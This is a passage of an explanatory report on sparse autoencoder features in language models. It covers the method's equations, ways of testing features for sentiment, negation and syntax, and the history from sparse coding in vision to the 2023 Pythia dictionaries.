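# Sparse autoencoder features for sentiment, negation and syntax in language models

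## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it is tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each internal state of the larger network, a long vector of numbers that is hard for people to interpret, as a short list of active units from a large set. These units are called features. Many features activate on text that people can describe in a few words. Since 2023, researchers have claimed in a growing number of papers that some features match linguistic properties, such as the tone of a passage, the negation of a clause, or whether a subject is singular or plural. The strength of that claim depends on what a feature is and what counts as a match.

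### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is usually understood. Each token has one vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its results back. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

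An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. In a model that writes from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The film was not good", the word "not" can therefore affect the activation at "good" but cannot affect the activation at "film". Researchers looking for negation or grammatical agreement inside a model have to examine the right token as well as the right layer.

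The MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix and applies the same non-linear function to each resulting number. Each output is a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning because the function acts on each one separately, which can favour an arrangement where one neuron stands for one property. The residual stream has no comparable units, since one could scramble its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing the model's behaviour.

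Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The main advantage claimed for SAEs is that they produce monosemantic units, which respond to only one thing.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one property also shifts the readings for others a little. If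 most properties are absent most of the time, this interference is rarely a problem, and the benefit of storing more properties outweighs it. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small artificial networks.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a single neuron responds to several properties. Bricken and colleagues consider a case with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one property, the average loss (the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two properties, even without superposition.

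### The equations

Suppose that properties do correspond to directions and that only a few are present at a time. Then one can try to recover the directions from a large pile of activations, a problem known to mathematicians as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap, approximate way of doing it. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the SAE takes an activation x and computes:

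c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. Multiplying x by M measures how far x points along each direction, the bias b shifts each measurement up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result c, called the code, lists the strength of every feature, and ideally most of these strengths are zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions, each weighted by its strength.

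A dictionary usually has more features than the activation space has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. They learned separate directions for detecting a feature and for rebuilding the activation, while Cunningham and colleagues used the same direction for both.

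Training adjusts M and b to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The squared error grows as the reconstruction gets worse. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths in the code, and it pushes the SAE towards reconstructing each activation from few features. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths to match, without using fewer features. The loss has no term for grammar, tone or the model's next-token predictions.

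In a made-up two-dimensional example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), used for both encoding and decoding, and each has a bias of −0.2. For the activation (1.8, 0.1), the measurements along the three directions are 1.8, 0.1 and −1.16. Adding the biases gives 1.6, −0.1 and −1.36, and applying ReLU gives the code (1.6, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (1.6, 0), so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. With α = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.16, for a loss of 0.21.

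The active feature is too weak, since a strength of 1.8 would have reconstructed the input better. The bias is the immediate cause here, though it also removed a reading of 0.1 on the feature with direction (0, 1), which might be mere interference. The L1 penalty also lowers the strength. If the active strength could be chosen freely, the value with the lowest loss would be 1.75 for α = 0.1, 1.6 for α = 0.4, and 1.8 only with no penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use the term shrinkage for this effect, in which the L1 penalty makes an SAE systematically underestimate how strongly its features are present.

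Two later designs drop the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its training penalty depends on the number of active features instead of their size. In the toy example, without the biases, TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.2 both give (1.8, 0, 0) and a squared error of only 0.01.

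Shrinkage also occurs outside toy examples. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, froze the choice of which features were active on each token, and searched for the strengths that would best rebuild the activation. The strengths rose on average in the ReLU models, as expected if the penalty had been reducing them, but not in the TopK models. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses TopK to avoid this bias. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a drawback of TopK: a feature that is no longer selected receives no training signal and "dies", so training needs an extra loss term to revive such features.

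No SAE design reconstructs activations perfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features, the model's predictions worsened to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An SAE can therefore lack a good feature for a linguistic property that the model represents well.

### Precision and recall

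This report focuses on three linguistic properties. Sentiment is the attitude a text expresses, which most datasets reduce to positive or negative. Negation denies all or part of a statement, through words such as "not", "never" and "without" or prefixes such as "un-". Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences, including rules such as subject-verb agreement, which requires "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

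Training leaves an SAE's features numbered and unlabelled, so any link to these properties is a claim that somebody makes afterwards. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, keep the two sides apart: a feature is a number that the SAE computes, and a concept is a characteristic of the text that people can put into words. To say that the feature aligns with the property can then mean three things:

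- it fires only where the property is present (precision);
- it fires everywhere the property is present (recall);
- changing it changes the model's output in the way the property would lead one to expect (causal effect).

Bricken and colleagues tested features separately for specificity, sensitivity and downstream behaviour. A feature can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Precision and recall are calculated by counting tokens. In an invented example, a text of 1,000 tokens contains 40 negated ones, and a feature fires on 30 tokens, 27 of them negated.

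| | Negated | Not negated |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 27 | 3 |
| Feature silent | 13 | 957 |

Precision is 27/30 = 0.90 and recall is 27/40 = 0.675. The feature is rarely wrong when it fires, but it misses about a third of the cases. Accuracy would hide these misses, because the feature is right on 984 of 1,000 tokens, while one that never fired would still be right on 960.

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises with the strength of the firing, from 25% among the weakest to 98% among the strongest. Looking only at a feature's top examples therefore tends to overstate its precision. Recall was less consistent, as the feature did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another Arabic feature fired instead. Over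 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's strength and an automatic test for Arabic script was 0.74.

Low recall can mean that the SAE has split a property across several features, or that a narrower feature activates in place of a more general one in some cases, which researchers call feature absorption. Either makes it hard to identify a single feature as the negation feature.

Arabic script was also an easy case, because the characters determine which tokens count as Arabic. Negation is harder because researchers have to decide which tokens are negated. In "The film was not good", they could choose "not", "good", or everything in the phrase that "not" governs, and the same feature can score well under one choice and badly under another. A feature that fires only on the word "not" would have perfect precision on a text full of "not", even though it would be detecting the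 word rather than negation in general. To check for this, researchers vary the wording ("never", "hardly", "without") and use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the property under study.

### Written descriptions and their scores

A dictionary may hold millions of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. They show it passages where a feature fires and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. To test the description, they have a language model predict from the description alone how strongly the feature will fire on other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the autointerpretability score. Peng and colleagues describe a simpler variant, in which the language model marks whether each text contains the concept, and the score is the agreement between those marks and the feature's values.

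A high score means that the description predicts fairly well when the feature fires on the passages tested, but the description can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every instance of "stop" earned a high score, even though it left out the negation, arguably the most interesting thing about the feature.

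They trace the failure to scoring that rewards recall far more than precision. Here, recall and precision measure how well the description predicts when the feature fires. The description "stop" has high recall because it covers every firing, but poor precision because it predicts many firings that don't happen. The terms are easy to confuse because the feature, when treated as a detector of the word "stop", has high precision and poor recall.

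Labels can also be vaguer than the property a researcher is looking for. Among features learned from speeches in the US Congress, Peng and colleagues list one described as "phrases emphasizing negation or absence". This is close to grammatical negation, but it would presumably also cover "a lack of funds", which contains no negated clause. A label like this is a reason to count how often the feature activates on negated clauses and how often on other text.

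### Ablation, patching and steering

Precision, recall and autointerpretability all concern when a feature fires, and none of them shows that the model uses the feature. Bricken and colleagues point out that because the SAE learns from activations alone, its features could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the network's own computation. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off activations, have a similar limitation. Ferrando and colleagues note that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

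To find out, one has to intervene. Write f for a feature's direction, c for its current strength and c′ for the strength one wants it to have. The edit to the activation is then:

x′ = x + (c′ − c)f

The model continues its computation from x′, and the experimenter compares its output with that of the unedited run. Because the edit starts from the original activation, it preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

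Ablation sets c′ to zero. If a feature helps the model predict Arabic characters, ablating it should make those characters less likely, and Bricken and colleagues found that it did. Researchers also ablate whole neurons and attention blocks, sometimes using an average value instead of zero because zeros can push a model into states it never normally enters, as Ferrando and colleagues warn. This is less of a concern for SAE features, which are zero most of the time. Shrinkage is a bigger problem. In the toy example, subtracting the recorded strength of 1.6 from (1.8, 0.1) leaves (0.2, 0.1), so part of what the feature represented is still in the activation even though the feature no longer fires.

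Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines the general technique as overwriting some activations with ones stored from another run and observing the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, stores the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere.

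With an SAE, researchers can copy the strength of a single feature from one input to another, instead of the whole activation, as Cunningham and colleagues did with small sets of features. Minimal pairs suit this well. If researchers copy one feature's strength from "The film was not good" to "The film was good", any change in how the model continues must come from that feature.

Steering adds or subtracts a direction at a strength the experimenter chooses, often well beyond what the text itself would produce. Ferrando and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtracting a multiple of a sentiment direction from the residual stream made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Bricken and colleagues gave the model a list of counting numbers to continue, pinned the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and sampled the output.

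These tests can give conflicting results. A feature may steer well yet have little effect when ablated, perhaps because the model seldom relies on it in ordinary text, or because later layers compensate for the loss. Ferrando and colleagues list this compensation among the ongoing problems of causal experiments. Steering is the easiest test to pass, since a strong enough push can change the output whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Ablation and patching stay closer to what the model does on its own.

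Whichever test is used, the expected result has to include what should stay the same. Making "are" less likely after "The keys" by ablating a supposed plural-subject feature is weak evidence if the ablation also changes the scores of half the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues measured how widely such effects spread in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Ablating one feature effectively changed 10 to 14% of the next-token scores over 16 tokens, compared with about 60% for deleting one coordinate of the residual stream. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, even 10 to 14% is thousands of scores at each position.

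## Forerunners before 2023

### From images to word vectors

The two-part loss of an SAE goes back to vision research. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to edges of a particular position, angle and size. They described a patch of an image as a weighted sum of small patterns, and looked for the patterns that minimise:

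E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared difference, summed over pixels, between the patch I and its reconstruction from patterns φᵢ with weights aᵢ. The function S penalizes spreading the reconstruction over many patterns, λ sets the strength of this penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. One function they tried, S(x) = |x|, is the L1 penalty used in later SAEs, and two others gave similar results. Their method had no encoder, so it searched for the best weights for each patch by repeated adjustment, whereas an SAE computes them in a single step.

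Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs. Most of the patterns became short edges at a particular place and angle. They roughly resembled the responses of simple cells, but were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells. Principal components analysis, which allows only directions at right angles to one another, had given patterns that spread across the whole patch. When Olshausen and Field tested their method on artificial images built from known components, it recovered those components even when they overlapped. Their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes that, like most SAE dictionaries, have more elements than the input has effective dimensions.

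The idea came to language research through word vectors. Tools such as GloVe and word2vec assign each word one vector based on the words that occur around it in a large body of text. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding to four published sets of these vectors. It turned GloVe's 300-dimensional vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones in which 91% of the entries were zero.

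Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to judge whether the new dimensions meant anything to people. A judge sees the four words that score highest on one dimension, plus an intruder that scores low on it but high on another, and tries to pick out the intruder. If the four words have something in common, the intruder should stand out, as "identity" does among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Three judges averaged 57% accuracy on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones. (The paper's running text mistakenly gives these figures as agreement between the judges, which rose from 70% to 77%.) The test covered the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set of vectors.

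In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) replaced the search with an autoencoder trained on GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 common words. It had 1,000 hidden units with values between 0 and 1. An L1 penalty strong enough to produce coherent dimensions made reconstruction worse, so they used two other penalties. The first applies when a unit's average value over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A unit could meet that target by being weakly active for every word, so the second penalises z(1 − z) for each value z, which is zero only when z is 0 or 1.

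For the word intrusion test, they drew 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random and took the majority answer of three crowd workers on each. The percentages of intruders found were:

| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

Faruqui and colleagues' method did much worse here than in their own test. The random sampling probably explains part of the gap, since high-variance dimensions may well be the most coherent. The comparison also favours SPINE somewhat, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned it on an automatic measure of coherence, while Faruqui and colleagues tuned theirs on word similarity. Even so, the original dimensions scored barely above guessing, and tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a rise to 68% or more.

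Making the dimensions of word vectors more readable did little to improve sentiment classification. On sentences from film reviews, Subramanian and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.4% with GloVe and fell from 73.5% to 72.7% with word2vec. Their classifiers used the average of a sentence's word vectors, which discards word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are represented identically. A word's vector is also the same in every sentence, so no dimension can show that a particular "good" is negated.

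Word vectors can encode some grammar, because the form of a word often reveals its category. *Word Equations* (2020) presents a sparse code that represents each word as a weighted sum of other words and named grammatical categories. Its entry for "reefs" includes a weight of 0.35 on plural nouns, which is right, but also 0.28 on verbs. No such code can capture subject-verb agreement, which depends on how two words relate within a sentence.

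### The sentiment unit

A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time and updates a running state, so its units can respond to context. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted simple classifiers to the network's final state on labelled text and noticed that a single unit corresponded to sentiment.

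On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit's final value classified 92.30% correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, and the best method at the time reached 94.09%. Radford and colleagues took the small difference between the first two figures to suggest that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because other units could carry the same information. Training a classifier on the remaining 4,095 units would test whether they do.

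Radford and colleagues also generated reviews while holding the unit at +1 or −1, an early case of steering. At +1, the network produced praise for hammocks and trousers. At −1, it mostly produced complaints about broken or badly fitting goods, although some of these reviews also contained positive sentences, and one began "Great little item". They suggest that the positive sentences may reflect the training data, in which five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. They printed sample reviews but did not report how often the intervention worked.

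The experiment showed that a single unit in a network can come to represent a linguistic property without any training signal for it. It is weak evidence about what most units do, because Radford and colleagues found the unit by looking for units that help classify sentiment and did not describe the other 4,095. Sentiment is also unusually useful for predicting the text of reviews, as they point out, so it may be more likely than other properties to get its own unit.

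The network's architecture may also have helped. A gate multiplies each unit separately, which Radford and colleagues suggest could encourage properties to correspond to single units. A transformer's residual stream has no comparable mechanism favouring single coordinates.

The accuracy figures also did not establish that the unit was monosemantic, because they came from reviews, nearly all of which express an opinion. A unit that separates good reviews from bad ones might also respond to something unrelated in a recipe or a news report, and no one had measured its precision on such text.

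### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, looked for meaningful directions in BERT, a 12-layer transformer in which each token can attend to words on both sides. Like the dimensions of word vectors, the raw coordinates of its activations made no sense to them. Since every layer adds its output to what came before, they expected information from lower layers to persist in higher ones, and therefore learned a single dictionary from the activations of all the layers together:

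x = Φα + ε

Each column of Φ is a direction, which Yun and colleagues call a transformer factor. The entries of α are the strengths of the factors, which are nonnegative and mostly zero, and ε is a small error. The team, which included Olshausen, fitted the model by alternating between the strengths and the directions, much as Olshausen and Field had fitted their image code.

Yun and colleagues averaged each factor's 1,000 largest strengths at each layer to see where in the network it emerges. Factors that peaked in early layers usually corresponded to one sense of one word. Those that peaked later corresponded to patterns in phrases and sentences or, at the highest level, across longer stretches of text. The curves for these two later groups looked alike, so the researchers told them apart by reading the examples.

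The low-level factor that Yun and colleagues tested most thoroughly responds to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". Before the first layer it did not distinguish the verb from other uses such as "left hand", but by layer 4 the two were almost completely separate. On the Brown corpus, where people have labelled each word's part of speech, a classifier using only the factor's strength at layer 4 identified the verb with 97.2% precision and 95.8% recall. A version of BERT trained for part-of-speech tagging scored 97.5% and 95.2%. The factor captures a real syntactic distinction, but only for one word, and a factor for verbs in general would have to pass the same test on thousands of verbs.

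Some mid-level factors are syntactic in a broader sense. One fires on lists of nouns, such as "badgers, foxes, weasels". This pattern accounted for 8% of its top 200 examples at layer 4, 98.5% at layer 6 and all of them at layer 8. Other mid-level factors fire on conversions between units of measurement, as in "56 inches (140 cm)", or on reports of unfortunate events. Because the percentages come only from the strongest examples, they probably overstate how precise the factors are overall.

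Yun and colleagues examined a factor for consecutive adjectives more closely by editing one of its top examples, a description of an album in a review. The factor's strength at layer 8 changed as follows:

| Version of the text | Strength |
|---|---|
| Original, with mostly positive adjectives | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
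| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Adjectives masked, except "thrilling" and "silly" | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence with a quotation mark | 0.0 |

They read the results as confirming the label. The factor still activates when negative adjectives replace positive ones, so it isn't a detector of positive sentiment. But a long run of neutral adjectives activated it less than the shortened text, which kept only "thrilling and sometimes downright silly". A factor that responded only to consecutive adjectives should do the opposite. This one seems to respond partly to evaluative language, which fits its other top examples, most of them from reviews. A pattern that looks syntactic in a list of top examples can thus be confounded with the kind of text in which it usually appears.

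Yun and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a high-level factor's strength by masking random words and fitting a linear model. One factor fired when a passage repeated itself, whatever the repeated words were, and another fired at the start of biographies. None of the examples in the main text concerns negation. Yun and colleagues did not ablate or steer any factor, so their work does not show whether BERT uses these directions.

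### Superposition and the proposal to use SAEs

These studies had found sparse codes more readable than raw coordinates but had not explained why a network would store its information that way. Elhage and colleagues offered an explanation in 2022 through experiments on superposition. They trained small ReLU networks on artificial inputs with more properties than the networks had dimensions, and studied when superposition arose.

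A made-up case shows why this can help. Two properties, x₁ and x₂, are each absent (0) or present (1), and the network has to pass them through a single number h. It can set h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuild the properties as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first is present, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct. Without ReLU the second output would be −1, so the non-linear step removes the interference. The scheme fails only when both properties are present, because h is then 0 and both outputs are 0, giving a total squared error of 2.

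If each property occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur together in 0.25% of them, and sharing h gives an average error of 0.005. Reserving h for one property and always guessing 0.05 for the other gives an average error of 0.0475. If each property occurs half the time, however, sharing gives an average error of 0.5 and reserving gives only 0.25. Elhage and colleagues found sharp changes, which they call phase changes, between such arrangements in their trained networks. They also used a network that calculated absolute values to show that a network can compute with properties in superposition as well as store them.

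In these experiments, the researchers had chosen the properties and could check how the network arranged them. Nobody has a list of the properties that a language model represents. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed SAEs as a way to recover the directions without such a list, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. SPINE had already applied autoencoders with sparse units to language. The report connected them to superposition and tested whether a very simple one finds the right directions.

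For the test, they drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about five of these directions on average, with random strengths between 0 and 1, and some directions occurred more often than others. They trained an SAE on the activations alone and compared its dictionary with the true directions:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ₉ maxⱼ cos(Dⱼ, F₉)

Here F₉ runs over the G true directions and Dⱼ over the learned ones. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Mean max cosine similarity is the average, over all true directions, of the cosine between each one and its closest learned direction. Like recall, it drops when the SAE misses a true direction but does not directly penalise learned directions that match no true direction.

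The SAE recovered almost all of the directions when the L1 penalty weight was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. With too weak a penalty, an SAE could reconstruct the activations accurately from the wrong directions.

The artificial data suited the method because they were exactly the sparse sums that an SAE assumes. They also had only twice as many directions as dimensions, and the report lists this limited superposition as one possible reason why real activations behaved differently.

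The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried to choose settings by looking for signs that had accompanied good recovery in the artificial data. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, because separately trained SAEs should converge on the same directions if there is one correct set. They then trained SAEs on the MLP layers of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, and the other signs did not match the artificial case either. The Conjecture team could not tell whether they had found the right settings, or whether language models have a consistent set of true directions. They judged the SAEs by these geometric measures and loss curves, and did not examine which text made individual features fire.

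The report also estimated, with heavy caveats, that the small model might have more than 100,000 features, in which case extracting features from the largest models could cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted giving the number because many readers took it too seriously. He suspected that the SAEs had been undertrained, and he thought it was a mistake to divide the L1 penalty by the dictionary size, which weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew. He also cautioned that the directions an SAE finds may not be the ones that matter most to the network.

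The result on artificial data held up better. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reports replicating it successfully and mentions other replications, including one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Within a year of the interim report, Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had published results from SAEs trained on language models.

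## The first residual-stream dictionaries in 2023

Conjecture's interim report had not examined which text activates the features of a real language model. Sharkey took up that question with Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs and Robert Huben, and Cunningham and colleagues posted their results on 15 September 2023. The same work was also a workshop poster at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, so it is easy to mistake for several studies. The ICLR version lists Huben first, so later papers such as *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) cite it as "Huben et al., 2024".

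Conjecture trained SAEs on a small language model in 2022, and Anthropic's paper came out in October 2023, a few weeks after this one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) nonetheless credits Anthropic with the first SAE for transformer language models.

### Training on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues worked with two models from Pythia, a suite of language models built for research. Pythia-70M has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per token, and Pythia-410M has 24 layers. They ran each model over text from the Pile, a large public collection, and saved the activations at a chosen layer. They then trained an SAE on 5 to 50 million of these activations, which took less than an hour on a single GPU. Each layer got its own dictionary, whereas Yun and colleagues had fitted one dictionary to all the layers of BERT together.

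The SAEs had tied weights, meaning they used the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild the activation. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be nearly the same even without tying. Tying them halves the memory an SAE needs and leaves only one direction to interpret. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, though it sometimes did on MLP layers.

Cunningham and colleagues had to choose the penalty weight α, which trades accuracy for sparsity, and they found that this trade-off followed a smooth curve. If activations were built from one true set of sparse directions, the curve might be expected to bend at the point where extra features stop helping much. They took the lack of a bend as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments. Conjecture had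 raised the same doubt when its dictionaries of different sizes did not match.

### How they scored the features

To score thousands of features, Cunningham and colleagues adapted a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons in GPT-2. For each feature, it has these steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and record the feature's strength on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
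2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest strengths, show five of them to GPT-4 with the strengths marked, and ask it to describe when the feature fires.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the strength on every token of ten further fragments, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, which is the feature's autointerpretability score.

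GPT-3.5 made the predictions because the scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, and OpenAI's public interface did not provide these for GPT-4. Each score comes from only 640 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature that varied on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so dead and very rare features could not lower the average.

The paper reports results for the first five features in a dictionary for layer 1. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, this small sample is more representative than the hand-picked examples later in the paper.

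| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31. The description closest to syntax, "actions performed by a subject or object", has a negative score, so it did not help predict where the feature fires. GPT-4 may have described the feature badly, or there may have been no simple pattern to describe. The highest-scoring description lists several unrelated things, so a polysemantic feature can score well if its description covers enough of what it responds to.

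### The comparison with other directions

A score of 0.3 means little without something to compare it with. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M at each layer, using dictionaries with twice as many features as dimensions, and compared them with 150 directions from each of four alternatives:

- the individual coordinates of the residual stream;
- random directions;
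- principal component analysis (PCA), whose directions are all at right angles;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve.

SAE features scored much higher than all four alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. The SAE did about as well as ICA at layer 4 and was barely ahead of the alternatives at layer 5, the last layer. The coordinates of the residual stream scored no better than random directions, as expected if nothing in the architecture favours them.

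ICA was the strongest competitor even though it had far less data. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on about 4 million residual-stream activations because their software for it was slow. One of them said that the SAEs received 10 to 50 times more data, in the discussion below the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*. More data might have narrowed the SAE's lead, but ICA still could not have found more directions than the space has dimensions, which leaves little room for rare properties.

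The decline in later layers may occur because SAEs work less well there or because the scoring method does. Features near the end of a model are often easiest to understand by the token they make more likely, but GPT-4 saw only the text on which each feature fired. Cunningham and colleagues leaned towards the scoring explanation, and their case studies include a last-layer feature with an obvious role. However, a single example does not show whether the average feature in that layer is as easy to interpret.

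The SAE features' higher scores could have come from the way the features were tested, which mixed strongly activating fragments with random ones. This mix makes prediction easier, since even a vague description such as "legal text" separates court rulings from random web pages. To check this, the researchers also scored the features on random fragments alone. All the scores fell considerably, but the SAE features still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

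The SAE's bias was always negative in practice, so a feature was active only when an activation extended far enough in its direction, whereas a PCA direction counted as active across half of the space. To check whether this difference explained the SAE's lead, Cunningham and colleagues also reran PCA and ICA, limiting the number of directions active at once to the average number of active features in a comparable SAE. The limit removed only a small part of that lead.

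Features also scored about as well in dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues saw this as a point in favor of large dictionaries, which reconstruct activations more accurately without becoming harder to interpret. But a dictionary that small doesn't need overlapping directions, so high scores alone cannot show that an SAE has separated properties stored in superposition. Later work, including *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), questioned the scores themselves.

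### Patching features in sentences with two names

To test whether the model uses the features, Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification (IOI), a task that other researchers had studied in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Bob".

The experiment pairs each prompt with a corrupted one that no longer leads to the same answer, for instance because it uses other names. The question is how few features one has to copy from the original run to make the model behave as if it had read the original prompt. With bars marking values from the corrupted run, the edit is:

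x′ = x̄ + Σⱼ (cⱼ − c̄ⱼ)fⱼ

Here x̄ is the corrupted activation, cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are the strengths of feature j in the original and corrupted runs, fⱼ is its direction, and the sum is over the features chosen for copying. A feature with the same strength in both runs adds nothing to the sum.

Cunningham and colleagues selected the features by removing them from the set one at a time until removing another would do more damage than a chosen threshold. They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They varied the threshold to compare the number of features copied with how closely the model's behaviour matched the original. In the main experiment, they compared SAE features with PCA directions selected by the same procedure, using layer 12 of Pythia-410M.

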